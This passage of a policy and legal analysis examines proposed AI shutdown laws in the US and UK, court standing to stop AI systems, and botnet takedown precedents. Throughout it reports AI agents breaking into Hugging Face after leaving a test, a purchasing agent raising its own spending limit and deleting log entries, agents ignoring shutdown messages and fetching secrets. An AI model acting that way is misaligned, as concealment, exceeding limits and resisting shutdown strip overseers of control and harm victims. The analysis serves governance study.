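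The United States and China have agreed to talk about such cases. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a series of talks that it calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The next exchange is due by November.

A channel like this could save time. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it when it shut them out. A Chinese company in the same position might get its government to ask Washington whether an American developer had lost control of any agents. The channel would not let either government shut down systems in the other's territory, so a warning is useful only if the government that receives it can act at home. If Beijing reported an out-of-control American agent, the Commerce Department could use the power it tried in June, but that power would only bar foreigners from using the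 agent.

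## What would the proposed shutdown laws change?

The AI Kill Switch Act would give American officials the power to stop AI systems domestically, which they now lack. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down an AI system for all its users, American or foreign, and would make the company keep a working way to do so. In Britain, members of both houses of Parliament have proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems. Neither proposal had become law by the start of December 2026.

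### Who would need a switch

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company if the computing used to develop its AI system costs more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the technology to others, for instance through a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

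In the manufacturer's case, the bill would probably cover the developer of the purchasing agent's model. It might also cover the software firm that built the agent, if that firm earned enough, because the bill includes companies that operate a system incorporating such a model. It would not cover the manufacturer, which does not sell access to anyone, or a cloud provider that only rents out servers.

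A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. This duty may matter more than the power to give orders, because among the agents in Perez's data that nobody could have stopped, the technology to stop them was missing six times as often as the authority to do so.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that a legal minimum would help. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and then stop competing to be safer. This criticism applies to the bill because it sets no time limit for stopping a system. A procedure much slower than OpenAI's Control Room, which cuts off a model within 35 seconds, might satisfy the rules.

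But Thierer assumes that companies would otherwise compete on how well they can shut systems down, and there was little sign of that before July. A minimum standard would mainly affect the companies with the weakest controls. Homeland Security could also require timed tests and tighten the standard each year. Reason draws a comparison with commercial drones, a market that China came to dominate while American companies faced years of approvals. That comparison is less persuasive because the bill doesn't require anyone's approval before a company releases a model.

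### Triggers that come before harm

Homeland Security could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Most of the incidents on the bill's list would count even if they caused no harm.

| Trigger | Harm required? | Has the purchasing agent met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful shutdown instruction | No | No, because nobody has told it to stop |
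| Concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No | Probably, by deleting log entries |
| Loss of control: altering operational rules or safety restrictions without authorisation | No | Arguably, by raising its own spending limit |
| Loss of control: subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No | Arguably, by deleting log entries |
| Loss of control: gaining unauthorised access to its own weights | No | No |
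| Loss of control: disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting | No | Probably not |
| Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Yes | No |

Every trigger except the last could apply to power-seeking before it hurts anyone. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

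The list of triggers leaves out acquiring resources. An agent that rents computers or moves money without permission doesn't meet any trigger by doing that alone, although extra computers could help it keep running despite an attempt to stop it.

The loss-of-control triggers have another gap because the bill defines loss of control as the pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. The purchasing agent broke its spending limit while pursuing its assigned goal of reducing late deliveries. Its developer could argue that the definition doesn't cover an agent that uses unapproved means to pursue the goal it was given. Homeland Security might reply that escaping the limit had become a goal in itself, but it would be simpler for Congress to drop the reference to goals and list only the conduct.

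The reporting requirement for concealment has the opposite problem, because it sets no minimum severity. A developer would have to report even a few deleted log entries at a parts manufacturer within 15 days of learning about them, though the incident is too minor to need Homeland Security's attention. If a model with millions of users showed power-seeking behavior at even a small fraction of the rate in the SysAdmin tests, it could produce more reports than officials could read.

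All the triggers apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. Anadolu Agency notes that the attack on Hugging Face might therefore not have triggered the law, since it began during a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the same doubt and adds that the bill covers only systems offered to others, while one of the models was unreleased. That reading may be wrong, because the bill defines covered technology by its computing cost and applies the requirement of offering systems to others to the company. An unreleased model could therefore count if its developer already qualifies through another product.

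The testing exclusion is harder to overcome. The bill describes red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's agents had left, so their actions may not fall under that term. But they could still fall under "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Some exclusion is necessary, because developers would have a reason to run fewer sabotage tests if they had to report every successful one. Congress could keep the exclusion but end it once a system reaches computers outside the test.

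The posted draft of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). This is evidence against the concerns, reported in Reason's article, that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction" to the July attack. The early date may also explain why the bill fits the attack so poorly.

### Orders, fines and appeals

The secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Homeland Security's cyber agency. The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement. The company would carry out the order itself, since the bill gives officials no direct access to its servers. This makes sense because the company knows which machines run which model, but the government would depend on the company's competence.

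An order must be proportionate to the incident. When Homeland Security writes its rules, it must consider requiring companies to be able to apply graded measures:

- slowing the model's output, limiting users' access or reducing its computing power
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
- suspending it
- shutting it down
- moving work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version

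A hospital would care most about the last of these. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the bill doesn't require it to include any particular safeguard. The timing is also odd, because the graded measures are meant for a credible risk of an incident, while the secretary may give an emergency order only once an incident has occurred. A company could therefore be required to be able to respond to an early warning, while Homeland Security could still lack the emergency power to make it respond.

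After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. Officials must then check that it has, for example through an audit or inspection. These requirements would be an improvement on the EU's AI Act, under which nobody has to confirm that a system has stopped. They might have helped in July, when OpenAI found another version of the responsible models still running nine days after it had traced the attack. However, the bill has no rule for restarting a system and no expiry date for orders.

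Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He is probably right about an attack as short as July's, since companies would have 15 days to report an incident. The power would be more useful against misconduct that continues for weeks or a company that refuses to act.

A company that broke the law's general requirements would risk a fine of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it defied an emergency order. At $20 million a day, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose a year's revenue in 25 days, while one with $50 billion would lose about three and a half hours' revenue each day. The largest developers may have more to fear from the Attorney General, who could take them to court even before a violation occurs.

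The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days of the order. The bill gives customers neither option, although a shutdown might hurt them more than it hurts the developer.

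Thierer's worry about abuse is harder to answer than his worry about safety standards. He thinks a government off switch for any information technology would be extraordinarily dangerous, and he sees risks to free speech. Similar fears helped end a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch". A government that disliked a chatbot's political answers might search for a covered incident, and it could well find one because concealment is such a broad trigger. The company would have to obey while it appealed. The public might not see the evidence, because the bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws.

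The bill has written triggers, a required report to Congress and a route to court, all improvements on the private letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June. But it would leave in place the export-control power behind that letter, so officials could still use whichever law constrained them less. An order that expired after a few days unless a court renewed it would reduce the danger of abuse without slowing the first response.

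### Attackers, small developers and open models

As its title suggests, the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) treats the switch as a danger in itself. In Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, supports the law in principle but calls a shutdown button at every major AI company "a prize" for attackers, who might steal it, fake an order or demand a ransom.

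The bill would leave shutdown controls with each company rather than create a central one, so an attacker who broke into one company's controls would not gain control of the others. Some developers already have such controls and need to protect them whether or not the bill passes. Forged government orders are a newer risk, because the bill would accustom companies to obeying government orders quickly. The bill does not require companies to authenticate those orders, and Homeland Security's rules should add that requirement.

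Marlin also notes that shutting down a model doesn't undo what its agent has done. The agent may have left itself a way back into a victim's network, or found flaws that others can exploit. He wants a shutdown switch to cover what the agent "can do and touch". The bill's four required controls act on the model and its users, so the developer could cut off the purchasing agent's model while the manufacturer's extra servers kept running.

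The thresholds leave out other systems altogether. A developer that trained an equally capable model for $90 million would not qualify unless Homeland Security changed the definition. A company whose first product became a sudden success would not qualify until the following calendar year at the earliest. Published weights are a more lasting problem, since an order to the developer would not reach other people's copies. Ted Lieu argues that Congress should act now because advanced closed-weight models are already hacking other companies (Ted Lieu's office, 2026). That is a good reason to start with those models, but if open models catch up, as OpenAI expects, the law would cover a shrinking share of the danger.

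California's legislature has already passed a shutdown requirement, in SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to be able to shut them down fully, including during training. Unlike the federal bill, it would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The state's next attempt, SB 53, requires companies to report incidents but not to be able to shut down their models.

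Newsom's objection also applies to the AI Kill Switch Act. A law that misses some dangerous systems can still be worth having for the others, as long as officials don't treat every exempt system as safe. Thierer adds that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, so the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage. A long or mistaken shutdown could do so, because customers might move to a foreign model and stay there. The cost of maintaining a switch seems unlikely to be enough by itself.

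### Prospects in Congress

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, an entry on a legislation-tracking site, lists 12 cosponsors by 19 October, two of them Republicans, and no recorded votes. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027, after which he would have to reintroduce it.

His chances may be better in the new Congress. House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus, and their party will control both chambers from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But President Trump could veto the bill, and in September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

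A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Because this power covers development, it might reach a model that is still being tested. But a model would meet that threshold long after it had concealed its behavior or rewritten a safety rule, so the power would not cover most early power-seeking. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, is rewriting it, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes.

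### Britain's data-centre proposal

*Alex Sobel's amendment* in the UK Parliament would target data centres and the computers in them rather than the developer. Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding "last-resort powers" to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Ministers could make regulations letting the Secretary of State shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an "AI security or operational emergency".

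The amendment would cover hardware that the AI Kill Switch Act does not. If an open-weight model were attacking hospitals from a British data centre, officials could act without finding its developer or asking a company abroad for help. But the amendment would do little about the purchasing agent, because it targets catastrophic risks to lives, essential services or national security. The American bill could apply much earlier, but only through the company that offers the model.

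The option to stop a single AI system is important because closing a whole data centre could also cut off customers unconnected to the emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators would also have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. The government would give them as much notice as possible, and they could challenge its decision in the High Court. After an incident, an operator would have to take measures to reduce the risk and start monitoring for further incidents before it could resume. The American bill has no equivalent requirements for drills or restarts.

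Eleven MPs supported the amendment, but the government did not. The Commons completed its remaining stages on the bill in June, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed his own kill switch in the House of Lords. The government resisted that too, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. That is a fair warning about the limits of a British order against a model that also runs abroad, but a weaker reason to leave ministers without power over a system that is causing an emergency from inside Britain.

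The government instead tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the new clause as a very broad power to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Even on that reading, the clause would not let the government shut anything down.

MPs debated the bill again in late November. Miller, in *Cyber security*, reports that the clause covers incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and that the minister could not immediately give an example of such an incident. Miller's company, HelmGuard, found its agents skipping required reviews and changing colleagues' code. One tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but the company's defences blocked it. Because that attempt caused no incident, the bill would leave HelmGuard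 to decide whether to report it.

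## Who can ask a court to stop an AI system?

American judges can order a company to switch off an AI system even if none of the pending bills passes, but only if someone with the right to sue asks them to. Perez thinks courts are generally too slow and too dependent on claimants coming forward to deal well with small risks, and least equipped for a catastrophe that unfolds faster than a judge can act. The people most worried about such a catastrophe have the most trouble getting a hearing, because federal courts turn away anyone who has neither suffered an injury nor shown that one is imminent.

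### Injury, cause and remedy

The US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". In Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife (1992), the Supreme Court set out what a plaintiff must show:

- an injury that is concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent
- a link between that injury and the defendant's conduct
- a likelihood that a court order would remedy the injury

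Conservationists had brought that case over a rule that excused US agencies from checking how their projects abroad affected endangered species. Two members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see the animals and hoped to return. The Court held that hoping to return "some day", without specific plans, did not show an imminent injury. The Endangered Species Act let "any person" sue to enforce it, but the Court held that Congress cannot give standing to people who have no injury, a limit that would also apply to any future AI law.

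Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an incident in Australia in which a man wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his AI agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed someone else to make room for him. Under the American test for standing, the person who lost the place has a concrete injury, the agent's act caused it, and a court could remedy it by awarding the price of the class. A neighbour who only worries about what such agents will do next has no concrete injury.

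The neighbour's problem is that the harm lies in the future. In Clapper v. Amnesty International USA (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their conversations with clients and sources abroad. The Court ruled against them by five votes to four, saying that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that theirs depended on guesses about whom the government would target and what other judges would approve. Some of the plaintiffs had paid to fly overseas and talk in person, but the Court refused to count that cost because otherwise people could create standing by spending money to avoid harms they feared. However, the Court acknowledged in a footnote that a "substantial risk" of harm had sometimes been enough for standing, and later decisions have used that wording too. Hardly anyone can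 prove that an AI agent is certain to harm them, but a company whose passwords an agent has found might well prove a substantial risk.

TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021) concerned a credit bureau that had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could claim damages, and the other 6,332 could not. Goldberg and Hansen, in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, quote the Court's comparison of the second group to a woman who gets home safely after passing a reckless driver and so has no grounds to sue. That comparison applies to damages, but the Court also said that a person facing a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of harm may ask for an injunction to prevent that harm.

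### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI-safety advocate in Hawaii, tried to get such an injunction in May 2025. Representing himself, he asked a federal court to bar OpenAI's products from the state until the company could show it had comprehensive safety measures. He predicted lost jobs, damage to tourism, misuse of the Hawaiian language and interference with elections. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a political question for Congress and the president. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt answered that he was not comfortable leaving regulation to a president and a Congress that had done nothing.

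Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case that September. Her opinion, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), emphasizes the words "could", "may" and "potential" in Hunt's complaint. She held that each predicted harm was too speculative and that none would affect Hunt differently from any other resident. Hunt argued that his expertise gave him standing, as he believed it would under Hawaii Supreme Court decisions. Otake answered that federal courts apply a stricter rule. She cited a 1988 decision that a man's "computer expertise" did not entitle him to challenge US plans to launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack. She also quoted a California judge who had told other plaintiffs with fears about AI that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

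Hunt also failed on the remedy. The order he wanted might not reduce the danger, because other companies with similar systems would stay in Hawaii if OpenAI left. This reasoning is the most troubling part of the opinion because, applied strictly, it would protect every developer from a suit over a risk that several of them create together. It would do less to protect a company whose agent was attacking a particular victim, since stopping that agent would end the attack.

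Otake did not decide whether OpenAI's systems are dangerous, though she noted that OpenAI did not appear to dispute that using AI carries some risks. She also left the political-question argument undecided, and she let Hunt rewrite four of his five claims. Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reports that Hunt then filed an amended complaint and a new request for an injunction, and that on 9 October the judge told OpenAI to respond. OpenAI again argued that possible future harms are not an injury and that an order against one company would not prevent them, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). It is unclear how the judge ruled on the amended complaint.

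Hunt might have had a better chance in a Hawaii state court. The constitutional injury requirement does not bind state courts, and his reply brief, summarised in MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025), relied on Hawaii precedents. But he chose to file in federal court. If he had filed in state court, OpenAI could probably have moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge who then found that he lacked standing would have had to send it back instead of dismissing it. He would still have had to win under Hawaii law. Against his main claim, public nuisance, OpenAI argued that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from the use of a lawful product (MLex, 2025).

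### Companies that an agent has attacked

Hugging Face has the concrete injury that Hunt lacked. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim of unauthorised access sue for damages and an injunction on any of several grounds, one of which is losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Investigating the July intrusion must have cost far more than that. But the Act covers only knowing or intentional access, and OpenAI could argue that none of its staff meant its agents to break in.

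A victim could sue for negligence instead. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to make AI developers pay for harm regardless of fault, at least if they see AI as socially useful. The victim would therefore have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the developer holds most of that evidence. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that if a model behaves much as a criminal would, the victim should be able to put the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. This seems fair to a company in Hugging Face's position. But Ramakrishnan also warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and concludes that lawsuits cannot replace regulation in advance.

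A victim who can sue for damages over a past attack can't necessarily get a court order against future ones. In City of Los Angeles v. Lyons (1983), police had choked a driver unconscious during a traffic stop. The Supreme Court let him claim damages but not seek a ban on chokeholds, because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. On 12 July, with agents still inside its systems, Hugging Face would clearly have had standing to ask for an injunction, but that week it did not know whom to sue. By August it had locked the agents out and OpenAI had shut down the models, so Hugging Face would have had to show that another break-in was likely. OpenAI's later incidents might have helped it show this, and a company usually can't escape an order just by promising not to repeat what it did.

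Courts have applied the same distinction to less dramatic complaints. Raw Story, a news publisher, wanted to stop ChatGPT from reproducing its articles. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media Inc v. OpenAI Inc* (2024), the court found that ChatGPT was unlikely to do so, given how much other text the model had learned from. In July 2026 a federal court in California rejected a claim by Google users that its Gemini assistant, switched on in their email by default, "could have" collected sensitive information. According to Inside Class Actions, the ruling shows that plaintiffs must plausibly allege what an AI tool did, not just what it could do. That rule is reasonable for an email assistant but harder to meet for a power-seeking agent, because the logs of what the agent did usually belong to the company that the plaintiff wants to sue, and the agent may have deleted them.

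### States and attorneys general

States have had more success with future harm. In Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases, even though regulation in one country could only slow sea-level rise. The state was already losing coastline it owned, and the Court said that states deserve "special solicitude" when they sue. Hunt relied on this case to show that a partial remedy can be enough. Otake replied that Congress had specifically authorised challenges of that kind, whereas no statute gave Hunt a similar right. Congress could therefore make it easier to sue over AI risks by creating such a right, though plaintiffs would still need a concrete interest of their own.

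Governments can't sue over a predicted injury either. In April 2025 the US government sued to stop Hawaii from suing oil companies over climate change, and Hawaii sued the companies the next day. A year later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss* (2026) dismissed the federal suit for lack of standing. The judge found that predicting how "a yet-to-be-filed lawsuit" might one day injure the government does not establish a concrete injury, as quoted in Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Judge rejects Trump administration bid to block Hawaii climate lawsuit*.

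A state attorney general who sues in the state's own courts avoids most of these obstacles. The attorney general could claim public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everybody shares, such as clean water or a passable road. A private person can usually sue over a public nuisance only if it hurt them differently from everyone else, which would have been a problem for Hunt in any court. The attorney general speaks for the public and does not have to show a personal injury. Judges can order the defendant to end the nuisance, sometimes before it does any damage, if the damage is nearly certain.

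Some courts resist applying nuisance law to companies that sell lawful products. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. An attorney general who had records of AI agents attacking hospitals would have a much better case than one who had only a forecast about future models.

State attorneys general can also seek court orders under consumer-protection law. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). That law allows the state to seek an injunction against anyone "likely to violate" it, so officials needn't wait until a customer is harmed. It is easier to apply to a developer that has made false claims about its safeguards than to one whose agent has unexpectedly misbehaved. Axios reports that more than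 a dozen attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident. Those requests may lead to suits under consumer, privacy or computer-crime laws.

Laws written for AI give attorneys general limited powers. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, but a penalty does not shut down a system. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the US Attorney General the stronger power to go to court before a violation occurs.

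### Suing on the public's behalf

Legislators could also let private people enforce AI laws by giving them a private right of action. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that political gridlock in Washington leaves firms like his to act almost as "private attorneys general". His firm has an interest in saying so, but an official who fears or admires a powerful company may indeed do nothing.

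Goldberg and Hansen, writing for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argue against such rights. They think deciding when to punish a developer takes a prosecutor's judgement, which a lawyer paid by results lacks. Their evidence comes from older laws. Under a statute on unwanted calls and texts, plaintiffs can recover up to $1,500 per message, and they filed 2,788 cases in 2024, 67% more than the year before. One woman sued more than 600 hotels over the disability information on their websites without intending to stay at any of them.

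The paper sometimes overstates its case. It says the Supreme Court held in Spokeo v. Robins (2016) that a man with errors in his online profile should have his suit dismissed. The Court sent the case back for reconsideration, and the appeals court let it continue. But the paper's disability example does show a problem with the most natural compromise, which is to let private plaintiffs ask for an injunction but no money. Federal disability law already limits private suits against businesses this way, but it makes a losing business pay the plaintiff's lawyers, and that has been enough to attract serial litigants. An AI law might avoid this by requiring evidence of specific conduct, such as an agent disabling its monitoring, before a private case can begin. Plaintiffs in federal court would need an injury anyway, so the right to sue would mainly help people who have been harmed or are about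 to be.

A qui tam suit is the one established way for someone to sue without having been injured themselves. Under the False Claims Act of 1863, a private person can sue somebody who has defrauded the federal government. The plaintiff files in secret, the Justice Department decides whether to take over the case, and the plaintiff keeps between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. In 2000 the Supreme Court explained that this is allowed because the government was injured and the law assigns part of its claim to the plaintiff, much as a creditor can sell a debt.

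Congress might use the same device for AI by assigning to private people a claim that belongs to the government. As it stands, the False Claims Act is of little use for stopping an agent, because it covers false bills and similar fraud and leads to payment, usually after years. An engineer could still use it against a developer that knowingly sold the government a model whose shutdown controls did not work. The Act's constitutionality is also disputed. A federal judge in Florida held in 2024 that unappointed private citizens cannot constitutionally sue on the government's behalf, though other courts have upheld such suits.

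The table shows that most potential applicants in the manufacturer's case would fail. The third row describes a hypothetical in which the purchasing agent goes further than it has so far.

| Applicant | Injury | Likely result in an American court |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Unauthorised cloud contract, altered account | Standing to sue the software firm, but it can close the agent's account itself |
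| Cloud provider | None while the firm pays its bills | No case yet |
| Supplier whose ordering system the agent has broken into | Unauthorised access, cost of investigating | Standing for damages, and for an injunction if the intrusion continues or is likely to recur |
| Rival supplier that lost orders | Lost sales | Possibly standing, but probably no valid claim, since the manufacturer may buy from anyone |
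| State attorney general | None needed in state court | No public nuisance, though perhaps a consumer case if the software firm lied about the agent's limits |
| AI-safety expert who lives nearby | None | No standing in federal court |
| Accounts clerk suing for the government | The government's, if the firm has billed it falsely | No case on these facts |
| The agent | None that a court recognises | Cannot sue |

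The agent's manufacturer and a supplier it has already harmed have the easiest legal routes to stopping it, and the manufacturer does not need a court to do so.

### Wider access in the Netherlands

Dutch law lets a foundation or association sue to protect other people's interests, even if it has suffered no injury itself. Its governing documents must cover those interests, it must meet rules on governance and representation, and it must first try to settle the matter by talking to the defendant. In 2020 a coalition of such groups persuaded a court in The Hague to strike down the legal basis for SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to predict who might commit welfare fraud. The court found that the system was too opaque for anyone to check properly. The groups did not have to identify anyone SyRI had wrongly flagged.

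Dutch groups can use the same procedure against a company over harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. In 2021 Milieudefensie, an environmental group, won a court order requiring Shell to cut its carbon emissions by 45% by 2030. An appeals court overturned the order in 2024, partly because other companies could take over the fuel sales that Shell gave up. Hunt lost on almost the same point at the start of his case, whereas Shell had to argue the point with evidence. The appeals court also confirmed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions.

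A Dutch foundation could therefore probably get a hearing on whether an AI company was creating an unlawful danger. It would need strong evidence to win, and a Dutch judge would have trouble enforcing an order to shut down servers in Texas. But a court that hears the evidence can at least make the company answer it in public. The danger, as Goldberg and Hansen describe, is that any group with a lawyer could make developers defend their products repeatedly. The Dutch rules on who may represent the public seem a better safeguard against this than a rule that excludes everyone who has not yet been harmed.

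### An order before trial

A trial can take years, so anyone who wants to stop a running system needs a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case. The leading federal decision is Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), in which environmental groups tried to limit the Navy's use of sonar because it might injure whales. The applicant must show four things:

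- it is likely to win the case
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order
- the balance of hardship between the two sides favours the order
- the order is in the public interest

The Navy won, mainly because the Court gave great weight to its need to train. As Perez notes, the Court also held that showing a "possibility" of irreparable harm is not enough. An applicant therefore has to show that future harm is likely both to have standing and to get the order.

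Suppose the purchasing agent has broken into a supplier's ordering system and is reading its prices. The supplier is likely to win if it has clear logs of the intrusion. Money could make up for lost orders, so those would not count as irreparable harm, but it could not make a rival forget a secret price list. An order to keep the agent out of the supplier's system would do the manufacturer little harm. An order to switch off the underlying model would hurt thousands of innocent firms, so a judge would almost certainly refuse it.

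The recent cases against OpenAI fit this pattern. In 2025 Elon Musk failed to block the company's conversion to a for-profit business because a central issue in his case was a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Cameo, a company that sells personalised celebrity videos, had an ordinary commercial injury and wanted a narrow remedy. In February 2026 it got an injunction barring OpenAI from using the name "Cameo" in its video generator. The judge thought Cameo was likely to prove trademark infringement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026).

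A woman who said she was in physical danger got an even narrower order in April 2026. Her former boyfriend had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her while it reinforced his delusions about her, and OpenAI had suspended his account. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), dated 10 April, asked a California state court to act before a full hearing. Three days later the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May, when he would consider a longer injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

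The recorded attack on Hugging Face lasted more than three days, so a court can sometimes act fast enough to matter. But the order maintained a suspension that was already in place, which is much easier to grant than a new shutdown. In federal court, a private applicant usually also has to post security to compensate the other side if the order proves wrong. The security for halting a product with millions of paying users could be more than anyone except another large company can afford. The federal government does not have to post security.

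### Software on other people's computers

Courts have gone further against botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control from a distance. In February 2010 Microsoft asked a federal court in Virginia to cut off one called Waledac. It did not know who ran the network, so it sued 27 unnamed "John Does". Microsoft had itself been harmed, in part by the cost of handling the hundreds of millions of spam messages that Waledac had sent to its Hotmail service. The judge secretly ordered the company that manages .com addresses to disable more than 270 that the criminals used to send instructions. The computers remained infected, but most stopped receiving instructions.

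The Justice Department went further in April 2011 against Coreflood, malware that stole banking passwords. It sued under laws that let the government seek injunctions against fraud and illegal interception. A federal court in Connecticut allowed it to replace the criminals' servers with a substitute, which answered infected machines in the United States with a command to stop running the malware. The malware started again whenever a computer restarted, so the server kept repeating the command. Within ten days, the daily number of signals from infected American machines fell from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000. The government promised not to look at anyone's files and asked for owners' written consent before it removed the malware completely. In 2021, a federal judge in Texas let the FBI delete hackers' tools from hundreds of private email servers without asking the owners first.

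These cases show that a victim can get help from a court before knowing who is responsible. Hugging Face could have sued unknown defendants in July and asked for orders against the outside services the agents were using. The approach might also work against an agent running on an open-weight model, since the victim wouldn't have to find the developer.

But a botnet is easier to stop than a capable agent. Waledac and Coreflood needed instructions from their operators, and the Coreflood malware executed commands from whoever controlled its servers. An agent with its own copy of the weights may not need instructions, and a model that treats shutdown messages as untrustworthy, as some did in the SysAdmin tests, might ignore a command from the FBI.

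A judge who hears only one side can also stop too much. In June 2014 Microsoft persuaded a federal court in Nevada to give it control of 22 addresses belonging to No-IP, a small company whose service both criminals and many legitimate customers used. Microsoft meant to block only the criminals, but a technical error also cut off many legitimate customers. It returned the addresses within days and acknowledged that No-IP had not knowingly helped anyone commit a crime. A secret order against a cloud provider that hosts a suspicious agent could go wrong in the same way, so the court should hear from the provider and its customers soon after the order takes effect.

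### Who may contest a stop

Anyone ordered to stop an AI system can usually challenge the order in court. In Lujan, the Supreme Court said that a company or person whom the government directly regulates will ordinarily have standing, because the order itself is the injury. Federal law also lets people harmed by an agency's decision ask a judge to review it. Someone who wants the agency to act has a much weaker position, since courts generally presume that they cannot review a decision not to enforce the law. American courts are therefore more open to people who want an AI system to keep running than to people who want it stopped. This is partly reasonable, because a shutdown certainly costs somebody money, while the danger may never materialise. But it gives officials a reason to leave a system alone if they know that stopping it will lead to a lawsuit and that doing nothing probably won't.

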